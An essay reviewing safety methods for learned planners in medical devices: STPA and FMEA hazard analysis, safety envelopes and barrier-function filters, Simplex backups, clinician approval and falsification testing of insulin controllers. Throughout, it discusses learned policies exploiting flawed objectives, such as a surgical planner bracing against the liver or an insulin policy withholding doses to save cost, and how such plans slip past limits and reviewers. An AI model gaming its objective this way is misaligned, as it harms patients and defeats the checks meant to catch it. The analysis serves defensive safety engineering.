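| Sulaman and colleagues | 22 hazards | 21 hazards |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 44% of the safety requirements, 116 minutes | 33% of the safety requirements, 94 minutes |

The radiotherapy comparison is the only one of the three on a medical device, and its totals are the hardest to interpret. STPA's 99 unsafe control actions and the FMEA's 74 failure modes are different units, so the higher count doesn't mean that STPA found more dangers. The 74 may also be an error, because the same paper also reports that the FMEA found 104 failure modes in 74 steps of the treatment process. A different team did the FMEA years earlier, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

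The detail is more persuasive. Both methods identified the danger of treating the wrong patient. The FMEA listed the cause as "lack of attention". The STPA produced five scenarios, including an intercom connected to the wrong room, a patient who could not hear the question and a change of shift. One resulting requirement was that the machine should stay locked until somebody scans a wristband matching the treatment file, which works even when the operator isn't paying attention. But the analysis was far from exhaustive, because the other 98 unsafe control actions had only five scenarios between them.

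Sulaman and colleagues made a more even comparison, with one analyst applying each method to the same system, and concluded that the results were similar. They counted 13 hazards that both methods found, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. For example, only the STPA list included a car that brakes automatically when braking is unnecessary, while only the FMEA list included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. This conflicts with Leveson's statement in the handbook that STPA found everything the older methods did in every evaluation.

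The formula biologists use to estimate wild animal populations gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards in total. The two analysts found 30 between them, so about six would still be missing if the formula's assumptions hold.

The student experiment has the best data on effort. Three groups of seven students each used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. Leveson describes STPA as much less costly than traditional methods, which may be true for experienced teams, but these beginners needed more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the 44% and 33% "recall", but these are shares of everything the students wrote down with any method, so they don't show how many real dangers the students missed.

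None of these comparisons measured agreement between analysts, because only one person or team applied each method to each system.

It is also hard to know whether any method finds every cause. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with what goes wrong over the system's lifetime. Leveson mentions some blind tests of this kind, in which analysts did not know that an accident had occurred. Only STPA found the cause, but she gives no figures. In a 2014 review of methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari also reports that STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed in some systems.

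### STPA for machine learning

Recent studies have extended STPA to robots and devices that use machine learning, though they mostly examine the people and equipment around the planner. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. The team combined STPA with SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misreading the robot's state, not from component failures. The team responded by adding requirements, such as a waiting period after the patient changes posture and a fresh check after any interruption.

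MammoBot's software plans a path for the arms, and a radiographer approves it. The STPA covered only commands from people, so it lists the error of a radiographer approving a plan without reviewing its safety margins, but not that of the planner proposing a bad plan. The SHARD analysis did cover the planning step, using guide words for missing, unwanted, early, late and incorrect outputs. MammoBot is also required to keep the patient within 5 millimetres of the correct posture. A planner scored on that requirement might do well by gripping the patient too firmly, and an analyst who checked only whether the path was correct could miss this.

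In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) draw a control structure for a system in which a machine learning model recommends insulin doses. The structure includes the patient, the doctor, the glucose monitor, the phone app and the pump. They focus on an attacker who feeds the model false readings. The same unsafe control action, such as giving too much insulin when glucose is low, could result from an attack, a poor prediction or a bad objective. An analyst can therefore derive one constraint that covers all three causes, but still has to look for a bad objective separately.

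*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to support the analysis, which it describes as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. It also treats safeguards as controllers that can be unsafe themselves, and gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the gallbladder example, a force limit would be similarly unsafe if it made the robot let go suddenly while the surgeon was cutting.

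The work closest to the bracing planner is *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning. In an ordinary machine, each step of STPA corresponds to parts that engineers designed, but *RL-STPA* argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for a trained neural network. In the gallbladder example, an engineer can read the objective and the list of commands, but can't tell from inspecting the network when it will choose "hold".

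None of these studies tested whether analysts' hazard analyses covered, in advance, a harmful shortcut that a learned planner was known to take. Researchers could do this with fairly little effort by using the flawed objectives that Pan and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues have already built. One group of analysts would use STPA and another would use FMEA, and neither would see the trained policy. The researchers would then run the policy and count, for each group, how many of the harmful plans broke a constraint that the group had written.

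### Does it depend too much on the analyst?

Sulaman and colleagues warn that two analysts who start with the same information are likely to reach different results. In the gallbladder example, whether the constraint works depends on whether the analyst writes "tip" or "any part of the instrument". This is no reason to prefer FMEA, which also relies on somebody thinking of each failure mode. But it does mean that a manufacturer shouldn't treat a completed STPA as proof that nothing is missing. Two teams working separately, each with a surgeon, would find some of the omissions.

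### Too many commands to list

A surgical planner may send commands too often for anyone to review them all. RAVEN II's control software runs a thousand times a second, so holding a gallbladder for ten minutes would involve 600,000 cycles. Analysts can instead review broader commands such as "move", "hold" and "grip", and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at an abstract level and adding detail later. This approach suits SRT-H, whose upper policy already gives instructions in ordinary language, better than it suits the policy that operated on rabbits, which produced only movements.

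Even after a team groups the commands, there can be too many contexts to review. With five commands, four guide phrases and six yes-or-no facts about the situation, there are 5 × 4 × 2⁶ = 1,280 combinations, which a team could review in a few weeks. With 20 such facts, there are about 21 million. The team would then have to choose which facts to consider, and a planner may exploit one they left out.

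### Harm from a series of safe commands

STPA considers one command at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over a series of individually safe commands. It can catch some of this harm because a command's context can include earlier actions. For the cost-saving insulin policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, an analyst could write "the pump gives less than the usual dose when glucose has been high for three hours". This works because the glucose level reflects the combined effect of the doses.

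Hazards are harder to find this way when nothing records the accumulated harm. Suppose the gallbladder robot is allowed to press lightly on the liver for no more than ten seconds at a time. A planner could press for nine seconds, release for one and repeat. The liver would then be under pressure for nine minutes out of every ten, though no single press would break the rule. To prevent this, the analyst would have to realise that repeated light pressure might matter and add a constraint on total pressure over time.

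### No probabilities

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to estimate risk, but STPA is a worst-case method and gives no probabilities. Leveson argues that a failure rate would be meaningless for software because software does not fail at random. This argument is reasonable for programming errors, but a manufacturer with 99 unsafe control actions still has to decide which to deal with first.

Severity gives only a rough order. In the car study, the STPA analyst rated 16 of the 22 hazards as catastrophic, which leaves them tied for first place. FMEA scores separate the entries more finely, but a severe danger can rank last because it is rare, as the attacker did in the car study.

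A manufacturer can still identify hazardous situations with STPA and estimate their probabilities separately. For the gallbladder robot, engineers could count the simulated operations in which the shaft presses on the liver with more than F newtons. If this happened in 12 out of 10,000 operations, the estimate of P1 would be 0.0012. That estimate would apply only to the version of the planner they tested, and only as far as the simulated liver behaves like a real one.

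## Can limits on the planner make unforeseen plans harmless?

A rule that the planner must not press too hard on the liver protects patients only if the device enforces it. A manufacturer can enforce such rules with a safety envelope, which limits a plan's effects without anyone having to predict the plan. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends verified envelopes as a practical complement to testing and mathematical proof, because neither can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

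### Limits on actions, places and forces

The simplest limit is to remove some of the planner's commands. If a person sets the muscle relaxant, the anaesthesia pump's planner has 11 choices at each step instead of 121, and the number of possible plans for an hour falls from about 10²⁵ to about 3 trillion. That is still too many for anyone to review, but none of those plans can paralyse the patient.

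Surgical robots can keep a tool out of a forbidden region. Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025), in *Touching the tumor boundary*, tried this for breast surgery, where the surgeon has to cut around a tumour that may be hard to see or feel. Six users cut imitation tumours out of gel wax with a blade attached to a small robot arm, which pushed back when the blade came too close. The team set the boundary 4 millimetres from the tumour to allow for an accepted clinical margin of 2 millimetres and a tracking error of 1 to 2 millimetres. Users generally left less tumour behind with the robot's help, but they took 13.9 minutes on average instead of 9.8 and removed 17.5% of the imitation breast instead of 15.2%.

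A person moved the blade, so the experiment did not test a planner. But a planner's boundary would need the same allowance for tracking error, and the patient would lose some healthy tissue because of the allowance.

Rehabilitation robots usually have limits on force and speed. *Robotic Trail Maker Platform for Rehabilitation in Neurological Conditions* (2025) describes a robot that guides a patient's hand at about 15 centimetres a second and disables its motors above 40. *Neurotremor* (2025) describes a wearable device that limits its torque (turning force), how fast the torque can change and how far the joint can bend. A laboratory can test these limits without knowing anything about the planner, for example by commanding a speed of 50 centimetres a second and checking that the motors shut down.

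### Limits in insulin controllers

Patients already rely on limits of this kind in automated insulin delivery. The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, restricts the maximum dose while the patient wears the first pod, because the software has no record of how much insulin that patient needs. Omnipod says automated delivery can rise up to fourfold after that when needed.

Some pumps also let the user set a maximum for background insulin. Innolitics' *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* describes one such setting, which the manufacturer supported with bench and usability tests but no clinical data. On the Omnipod 5, however, changing the maximum background rate has no effect on the algorithm once it has started, so patients cannot restrain the software by lowering that setting.

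Too little insulin is also dangerous. Basal-IQ, an older system, suspends insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Innolitics reports that it must resume delivery after 120 minutes of suspension in a 150-minute window, to prevent harm from a long suspension. That rule suits software that suspends insulin only when glucose is low. A learned policy trained to save insulin, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues built, could withhold it 80% of the time without breaking the rule. An upper limit on the dose would not constrain such a policy.

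The American rules for these controllers contain no numerical dose limit. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. The manufacturer must provide representative clinical data, keep treatment safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and prevent harm from data outside the specified bounds. The controller may normally use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose.

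The manufacturer must also show that "all hazards are adequately controlled", which it can do only for the hazards on its list. The device must log its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, but it need not log the glucose level that the software predicted, so after an injury an investigator might be unable to tell a bad objective from a bad prediction. When the FDA authorised the first of these controllers, Tandem's Control-IQ, it warned that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" could still occur, as MobiHealthNews reported.

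Tight limits can also deprive patients of treatment. Omnipod 5 previously required users to leave automated mode if insulin delivery had stayed at its maximum for several hours, according to Close Concerns, a firm that follows the diabetes industry. Users lost automated control while their glucose was high. The FDA (2025) cleared an updated algorithm in December 2025, and Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* describes the changes as designed to reduce such disruptions.

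Cautious targets have a similar drawback. In company data that Close Concerns cites, 403 adults with type 1 diabetes lowered their glucose target from 150 to 110 mg/dL. They typically gained 2.9 hours a day in the healthy range, with little extra time below it. People whose glucose often falls too low might not do as well with a lower target, and they would be less likely to have chosen one.

### A simple controller in reserve

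If the Omnipod 5 receives no glucose reading for 20 minutes, it switches to a simpler mode and delivers no more than a preprogrammed background rate, Innolitics reports. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over from a complex one. But the pump switches because data are missing, while a full Simplex design would also switch if the complex controller had all its data and was about to cause harm.

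*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the main parts of such a design. The primary controller runs the system in normal operation and may be too complicated to verify. A monitor detects when the system is about to violate a safety limit and switches control to a backup. In one aircraft system, the backup simply rolls the plane and pulls up to avoid the ground.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to act before the system leaves the recoverable states, so engineers add a margin for how much the state could change in one time step.

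If the monitor checks only the current glucose reading, the backup may stop an insulin pump too late. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and 70 is the lowest safe level. At 120 with one unit still to act, the backup can stop the pump and the patient will end up at 70. With two units still to act, glucose will fall to 20 even if the backup stops the pump immediately, unless the patient eats. The current reading is a healthy 120 in both cases, so the monitor also has to count the insulin that has not yet acted.

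A monitor could respond to underdosing by switching the device to a conventional controller after glucose had been high for two hours. That should limit the harm from the cost-saving policy even if nobody knew the policy was saving insulin.

In a traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, so a patient would lose the benefits of the learned policy after one close call. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes switching back to the learned controller when it is safe, and retraining that controller after it produces an unsafe command. One of the paper's case studies is an artificial pancreas. After retraining, the patient would be using a version of the policy that the manufacturer had never tested, so the monitor and backup would have to prevent harm from any version.

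The backup also determines how much freedom the planner has. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex design can only permit states from which engineers have certified that the backup can recover. A crude backup therefore limits the planner tightly.

### Slowing a tool near a blood vessel

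A safety filter can correct the planner without taking over from it. It checks each command before the device carries it out and changes unsafe commands only as much as necessary (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026).

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the device and its surroundings. Engineers choose the function so that h(x) is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

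rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α × h(x)

The constant α is positive, so h(x) is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but not at all at the boundary, where it is 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that older barrier conditions were stricter and in effect never let the system move closer to the boundary.

Suppose a surgical tool is 5 millimetres from a blood vessel and must stay at least 2 millimetres away. Let h be the distance minus 2, so h is 3 millimetres. If α is 2 per second, the tool may approach the vessel at no more than αh = 2 × 3 = 6 millimetres a second. At 3 millimetres from the vessel the limit is 2 millimetres a second, and at 2 millimetres it is zero. A planner that always moved the tool at the limit would bring it closer and closer to the 2-millimetre boundary without crossing it.

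Suppose the robot measures a distance of 5 millimetres when the tool is really 3.5 millimetres away. The filter then allows a speed of 6 millimetres a second, although the correct limit is 3.

| True distance | Correct limit on approach | Limit with a 1.5 mm overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 6 mm/s | 9 mm/s |
| 3.5 mm | 3 mm/s | 6 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 | 3 mm/s |
| 0.5 mm | Must retreat at 3 mm/s | 0 |

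The last row matters most. If the error persists, the filter lets the tool come within half a millimetre of the vessel, but the filter's log records no distance below 2 millimetres.

Engineers can guard against this by subtracting the largest likely error from every measurement. With 1.5 millimetres subtracted, a reading of 5 gives a speed limit of 3 millimetres a second, and the tool stops at a reading of 3.5. The true distance is then between 2 and 5 millimetres, so the vessel is safe, but the surgeon may be unable to reach tissue 4 millimetres from it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops barrier functions that allow for errors in the estimated state.

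The calculation also assumes that the vessel is still. If breathing moves it towards the tool at 4 millimetres a second, the tool can advance at no more than 2. If the vessel moves at 8 millimetres a second, the tool must back away at 2 or more, and a filter that doesn't measure the vessel's movement won't make it retreat.

A larger α lets the planner work faster but leaves less time to correct a mistake. With α at 25 per second, the tool could approach at 75 millimetres a second from the same starting point. If the arm took a tenth of a second to respond to the filter, the tool would travel 7.5 millimetres in that time, far enough to go through the vessel. With α at 2 per second, it would travel 0.6 millimetres.

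### Filters on surgical robots

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, added a barrier filter to learned policies for a research version of the da Vinci robot. They defined an imaginary no-go zone between the instrument and the object it had to pick up. In ten trials, the filtered policy never entered the zone, whereas the unfiltered policy took the shortest path and so entered it every time. Ten trials can't establish a low failure rate, because a filter that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten.

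The simulations had 60 runs for each combination of task and policy. These results are for a no-go zone shaped like a cylinder:

| Task and type of policy | Entered the zone, no filter | Entered the zone, with filter | Finished without entering, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle, reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle, imitation | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation | 75% | 18% | 20% |
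| Move a block between pegs, imitation | 100% | 10% | 65% |

The filter made the needle-picking imitation policy much safer, mostly by preventing it from finishing the task. The policy succeeded 99% of the time when there was no zone to avoid. It had presumably learned from demonstrations of the direct route and did not recover well when the filter pushed it off that route.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a filtered robot that starts in a safe state will stay safe, yet some of their filtered robots entered the zone. The proof assumes that the error in the robot's learned model of its own motion stays within a measured bound. It also assumes continuous control, while the simulated robot moved in steps. One of these assumptions probably failed. A manufacturer that cited such a proof would need to show that the proof's assumptions hold inside a patient.

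Other surgical researchers have used barrier filters against other dangers. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps the robot inside an ellipsoid during each stitch so it can't pull the needle violently enough to tear tissue. In *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) simulated cutting around tumours in the digestive tract. They preferred a barrier function to an ordinary forbidden region because a forbidden region's constraint can change abruptly at the boundary and cause an unintended movement.

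Filters can have a similar problem. Jäger and colleagues point out that filters introduce chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. In a surgical instrument, chattering could become a tremor next to the structure that the filter is supposed to protect.

*CBF-RL* (2025) warns that a policy behind a filter may never learn to respect the limit, so the filter has to remain in place. If a software update accidentally disabled the filter, the robot in Hu and colleagues' trials would go through the zone again. *CBF-RL* instead filters the policy's actions during training and rewards safe behaviour. Its humanoid robot then climbed stairs safely with no filter. A device maker could train the policy this way and still keep the filter.

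### Harm that no limit covers

A limit protects only what someone has specified and the device can sense. Hu and colleagues entered the no-go zones by hand and left detecting them with a camera to future work. Their spatial limits also apply only to the instrument's tip, so the hypothetical gallbladder planner that braces the instrument's shaft against the liver would satisfy all of them.

Products have similar gaps. The Mako robot for knee replacement has a cutting window that the saw cannot leave, but *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* warns that the system recognises only bone, so the surgeon has to watch for damage to surrounding soft tissue. In the breast surgery experiment, five of the six users left some tumour behind despite the forbidden region. In two of those cases, the remaining tumour seems to have been small separate fragments that ultrasound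 may not have shown, so the boundary did not include them.

A limit can also be in the wrong place. Before an operation, a robot has to match the patient's body to the plan. The review *Robot-Assisted Dentistry* explains that if the match is wrong, the robot can carry out the plan perfectly and still misplace the implant. Any forbidden regions would shift by the same amount. Since the planner and the filter would both rely on the faulty match, neither could detect the other's mistake. Giving the filter a separate sensor would help.

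### Plans at the edge of every limit

Engineers usually test limits one at a time, but a planner may reach several at once. Suppose pressure and heat both damage tissue and their effects add up. An engineer finds how much of each the tissue can tolerate on its own and sets each limit at 80% of that amount. A plan that reaches both limits then delivers 160% of what the tissue can tolerate. To make this safe, the engineer would have to lower each limit to 50%, or to 20% if there were five such effects.

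In an ordinary device, two independent faults would rarely push pressure and heat to their limits at the same time. A planner could do it routinely, because if more of each improves its score, the best plan uses the maximum of both. A single limit on total damage would be less restrictive, but only an engineer who knew that the two effects add up would write one.

Plans can also be bad without coming near a limit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote control programs for a powered elbow brace to reduce the wearer's muscle activity while he completed a task. Separate software capped the torque at 9 newton metres and its rate of change at 55 newton metres a second, so the brace could go from no torque to full torque in about a sixth of a second. One program's torque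 peaked at only 1.55 newton metres for arm curls.

The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. With three of the five initial programs, he could not complete three curls with a 2-kilogram dumbbell because the brace interfered when he lowered his arm. This was an ordinary error. The box-lifting results are closer to an unanticipated solution. All five initial programs reduced activity in all four muscles, and he finished the task each time. However, he reported unwanted or jerky movements with two of them, and a third kept pushing his arms up while he was putting the box down.

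After one round of feedback, the wearer was happier with all five box-lifting programs, although some of his muscles were now working harder, so his comments reflected something that the muscle readings did not show. Nobody was hurt, perhaps partly because of the limits on the planner, but those limits did not make the assistance good. In a later test, he dropped a 17.5-kilogram bag of water and the brace kept assisting as though he were still holding it.

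### When stopping is dangerous

Most envelopes depend on the device having a safe state to return to. The hand-guiding robot has one, because the patient isn't strapped to it and can let go when the motors shut down. The elbow brace is less straightforward, because when its software detects a fault, it tries to reduce the torque to zero, which would leave the wearer suddenly carrying the whole load.

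Surgery may have no safe state. A robot that freezes while holding the gallbladder can tear it when the liver moves with the next breath. If the robot lets go, it may release tissue that the surgeon is cutting. Even the retreat in the vessel example could do damage if the tool was holding something.

Records of existing robots suggest that interruptions are a burden. *Evidence for robots* reports technical complications in 9.3% of hip replacements with the ROBODOC bone-milling robot, including cases in which milling stopped and the surgeon had to match the bone to the plan again. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyzes MAUDE reports, of which more than a quarter described a surgical delay and over 10% described an injury or abandoning the robot. The MAUDE figures are shares of reported events, so they don't show how often operations were interrupted.

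A manufacturer should therefore analyse the backup as carefully as the planner. For each phase of an operation, it needs to decide whether the robot should hold, release, withdraw or hand over to the surgeon, and estimate how long the surgeon would need to take control.

### Clinician approval as a limit

A doctor who has to approve a plan is also a kind of filter, and can notice dangers that nobody named in advance. How much this helps depends on how often doctors recognise a bad plan.

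In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe.

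The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those on which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. A researcher playing a nurse then tried up to three times to change their minds, and succeeded 5% of the time.

Doctors would probably catch fewer than 83% of a planner's harmful shortcuts. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the result. Unsafe recommendations were also common, so doctors had reason to stay alert. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were harmful and doctors responded at the same rates, they would reject about 350 good plans for every harmful one they caught, and a hospital would soon press them to approve more.

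People do worse when they have learned to trust the machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
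|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies found smaller effects or looked at different tasks. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but accepted half of them.

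Explanations of the AI's recommendations may not help clinicians much. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 doctors and found that they looked more at the AI screen, but not more at its explanations, when a recommendation was unsafe. They also did not look back at the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not fully correct the effect of a biased model. The paper recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first, as the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study did, and that they practise on deliberately wrong recommendations.

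Doctors and automatic limits also tend to miss the same harmful plans. Plans that get past the limits have ordinary-looking doses and movements, which a doctor is less likely to question. If limits block 90% of harmful plans and a doctor catches 83% of the rest, 1.7% reach the patient. If the doctor catches only half of the rest, 5% do. An insulin pump that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one, so its automatic limits have to work without a doctor's help.

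## Can testing find harmful plans before patients meet them?

Nobody can approve 288 insulin doses a day, so a manufacturer would want to find a pump's harmful plans before selling it. If those plans are rare, running the planner on ordinary simulated days is a slow way to find them. A tester can instead use a program that searches through meals, sensor errors and patients for a situation in which the planner chooses a harmful plan, much as the planner searches through possible plans for one with a high score.

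### Searching for a broken rule

Simulation-based falsification looks for inputs that make a system violate a stated safety property. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this is easier than proving that no violation exists, because the search need not be exhaustive. Falsification also needs fewer assumptions about how engineers built a neural network, so it suits learned policies.

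One common approach turns the property into a number, called robustness, which is positive if a simulated run satisfies the property and negative if it doesn't. If the property is that glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL overnight, the robustness is the night's lowest glucose minus 70. The search then has five steps:

1. Choose a scenario at random, including the size of dinner, the insulin taken with it and the sensor's errors.
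2. Simulate the night with the controller in charge, and calculate the robustness.
3. Change the scenario slightly and simulate it again.
4. Keep the change if the robustness fell. Occasionally keep one that raised it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Stop when the robustness is negative or time runs out.

With invented figures, a short search might go like this:

| Run | Change to the scenario | Lowest glucose | Robustness | Keep the change? |
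|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First random scenario | 96 | 26 | Starting point |
| 2 | Sensor reads 15 too high | 84 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | Larger snack | 91 | 21 | No |
| 4 | Smaller dinner, same insulin | 73 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | No snack | 66 | −4 | Violation found |

Random testing would find that combination only by luck. The program uses robustness to identify which changes bring the patient closer to danger, even while every night is still safe.

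### An artificial pancreas put to the test

In *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues tested an overnight insulin controller. Their program searched for violations of six properties and could alter nearly 130 values, including the time and size of dinner and the sensor's error at each five-minute reading.

| Property | Worst case found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
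| Glucose never exceeds 350 mg/dL | Violated, at 472 | Under 5 seconds |
| Glucose never stays above 240 for more than three hours | Violated | Under 3 seconds |
| No insulin when glucose is 90 or lower | Violated | About 90 seconds |
| Glucose never falls below 70 | Not violated, lowest about 75 | 53 minutes |
| Glucose is no higher than 200 around waking | Not violated, highest 180 | 58 minutes |
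| Glucose never stays at or below 70 for 150 minutes | Not violated | 59 minutes |

If the printed range of scenarios is correct, the virtual patient could take at most 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, or 1.5 units for a 150-gram dinner. The average virtual adult in Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues' *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014) would need about nine units. The search could therefore test severe underdoses at dinner but not overdoses, which helps explain why it found high glucose in seconds and no dangerous low in almost an hour. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that such searches offer very weak mathematical guarantees, so "not violated" means only that the program found no violation in the time it had.

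Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues later ran the actual control software, without simplifying it, in *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system* (2017), and used the violations they found to propose changes to the controller. A tester could put a trained policy into the same loop, since the search needs only the policy's outputs. Searching for violations of the three-hour rule would probably expose the cost-saving policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained.

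Testing for broken parts is different from testing for harmful plans. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, injected faults modelled on FDA recalls and adverse events. That is a good test of whether a controller can handle problems people have reported. But published analyses of MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, describe no confirmed case of a planner inventing a harmful plan, so a test modelled on those reports is unlikely to include one.

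### The likeliest path to harm

Falsification can produce a scenario so improbable that engineers reasonably ignore it. For example, almost any controller will do badly if a patient eats a huge dinner, takes no insulin and has a sensor that reads low all night. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in harm.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which a program called the solver chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error, at each time step. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the controller respond, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether harm has occurred. The solver learns by trial and error to cause harm through likely disturbances, and it loses points if a run ends safely.

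Suppose sensor errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and two sequences of three readings both lead to a dangerous low. In one, a single reading is wrong by four standard deviations and the others are exact. In the other, all three are wrong by 1.5 standard deviations. The second sequence is about 100 times as likely, so an engineer should deal with it first.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and told its developers which near misses were most likely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

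For an insulin pump, the tester would need to know how likely each disturbance is. Manufacturers publish sensor accuracy, but there is less data on how often patients eat without entering the meal into the pump. If the tester treats forgotten entries as independent when a patient forgets several in one bad week, the search will rank that week as far less likely than it is.

### A simulator in place of animal trials

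Medical regulators accepted simulated patients long before anyone tested learned planners on them. On 18 January 2008, the FDA accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials, according to a presentation by one of its developers, Cobelli (2022). By April, researchers in Virginia had permission to run a human trial on the basis of simulated testing alone. The simulator had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children.

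Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single-meal scenario only, which is narrower than later papers sometimes imply. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner in both versions, which is not true of real patients. The 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day.

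A search tends to push a simulator to the extremes, where it may be least accurate. The 2008 version described low glucose poorly because it left out the increase in insulin's effect when glucose falls below a certain threshold. Its developers corrected this in 2013. They also began to reject virtual patients with very unusual combinations of characteristics, to avoid simulating bodies that could not exist. This is sensible for estimating average results, but a search can't find harm to an unusual real patient if the simulator has excluded everyone like them.

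Planners can exploit flaws in the simulator used to train them, so a tester should use a different one. But *Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for monitoring and controlling glucose, cautions that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients.

### Recent tests of learned policies

Developers still test insulin controllers mostly on scenarios that people choose. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) reports stress tests on ten virtual adults. These tests are similar to those that regulators see before they allow a human trial. One test underestimated each patient's background insulin by 25%.

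*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests for language models that control an insulin pump. Its 212 three-day tasks, made from 32 designs, include hidden meals, exercise, illness and equipment problems. Claude Opus 5.5, deciding every hour, averaged 73.5 out of 100. OpenAPS, a conventional open-source controller, scored 71.2 while deciding every 15 minutes, and four other language models scored lower than OpenAPS.

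The model did badly in some cases, which the average does not show. In one, insulin leaked from a teenager's infusion site, so that only 15% reached her body. The model changed the infusion set once, which fixed the leak. When the leak returned on the second and third days, the model kept ordering more insulin instead of changing the set again. Her glucose was in the target range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. The error was a wrong diagnosis rather than an unanticipated solution, but a falsification program could start from this case and vary the size and timing of the leak to see how much worse the outcome could get.

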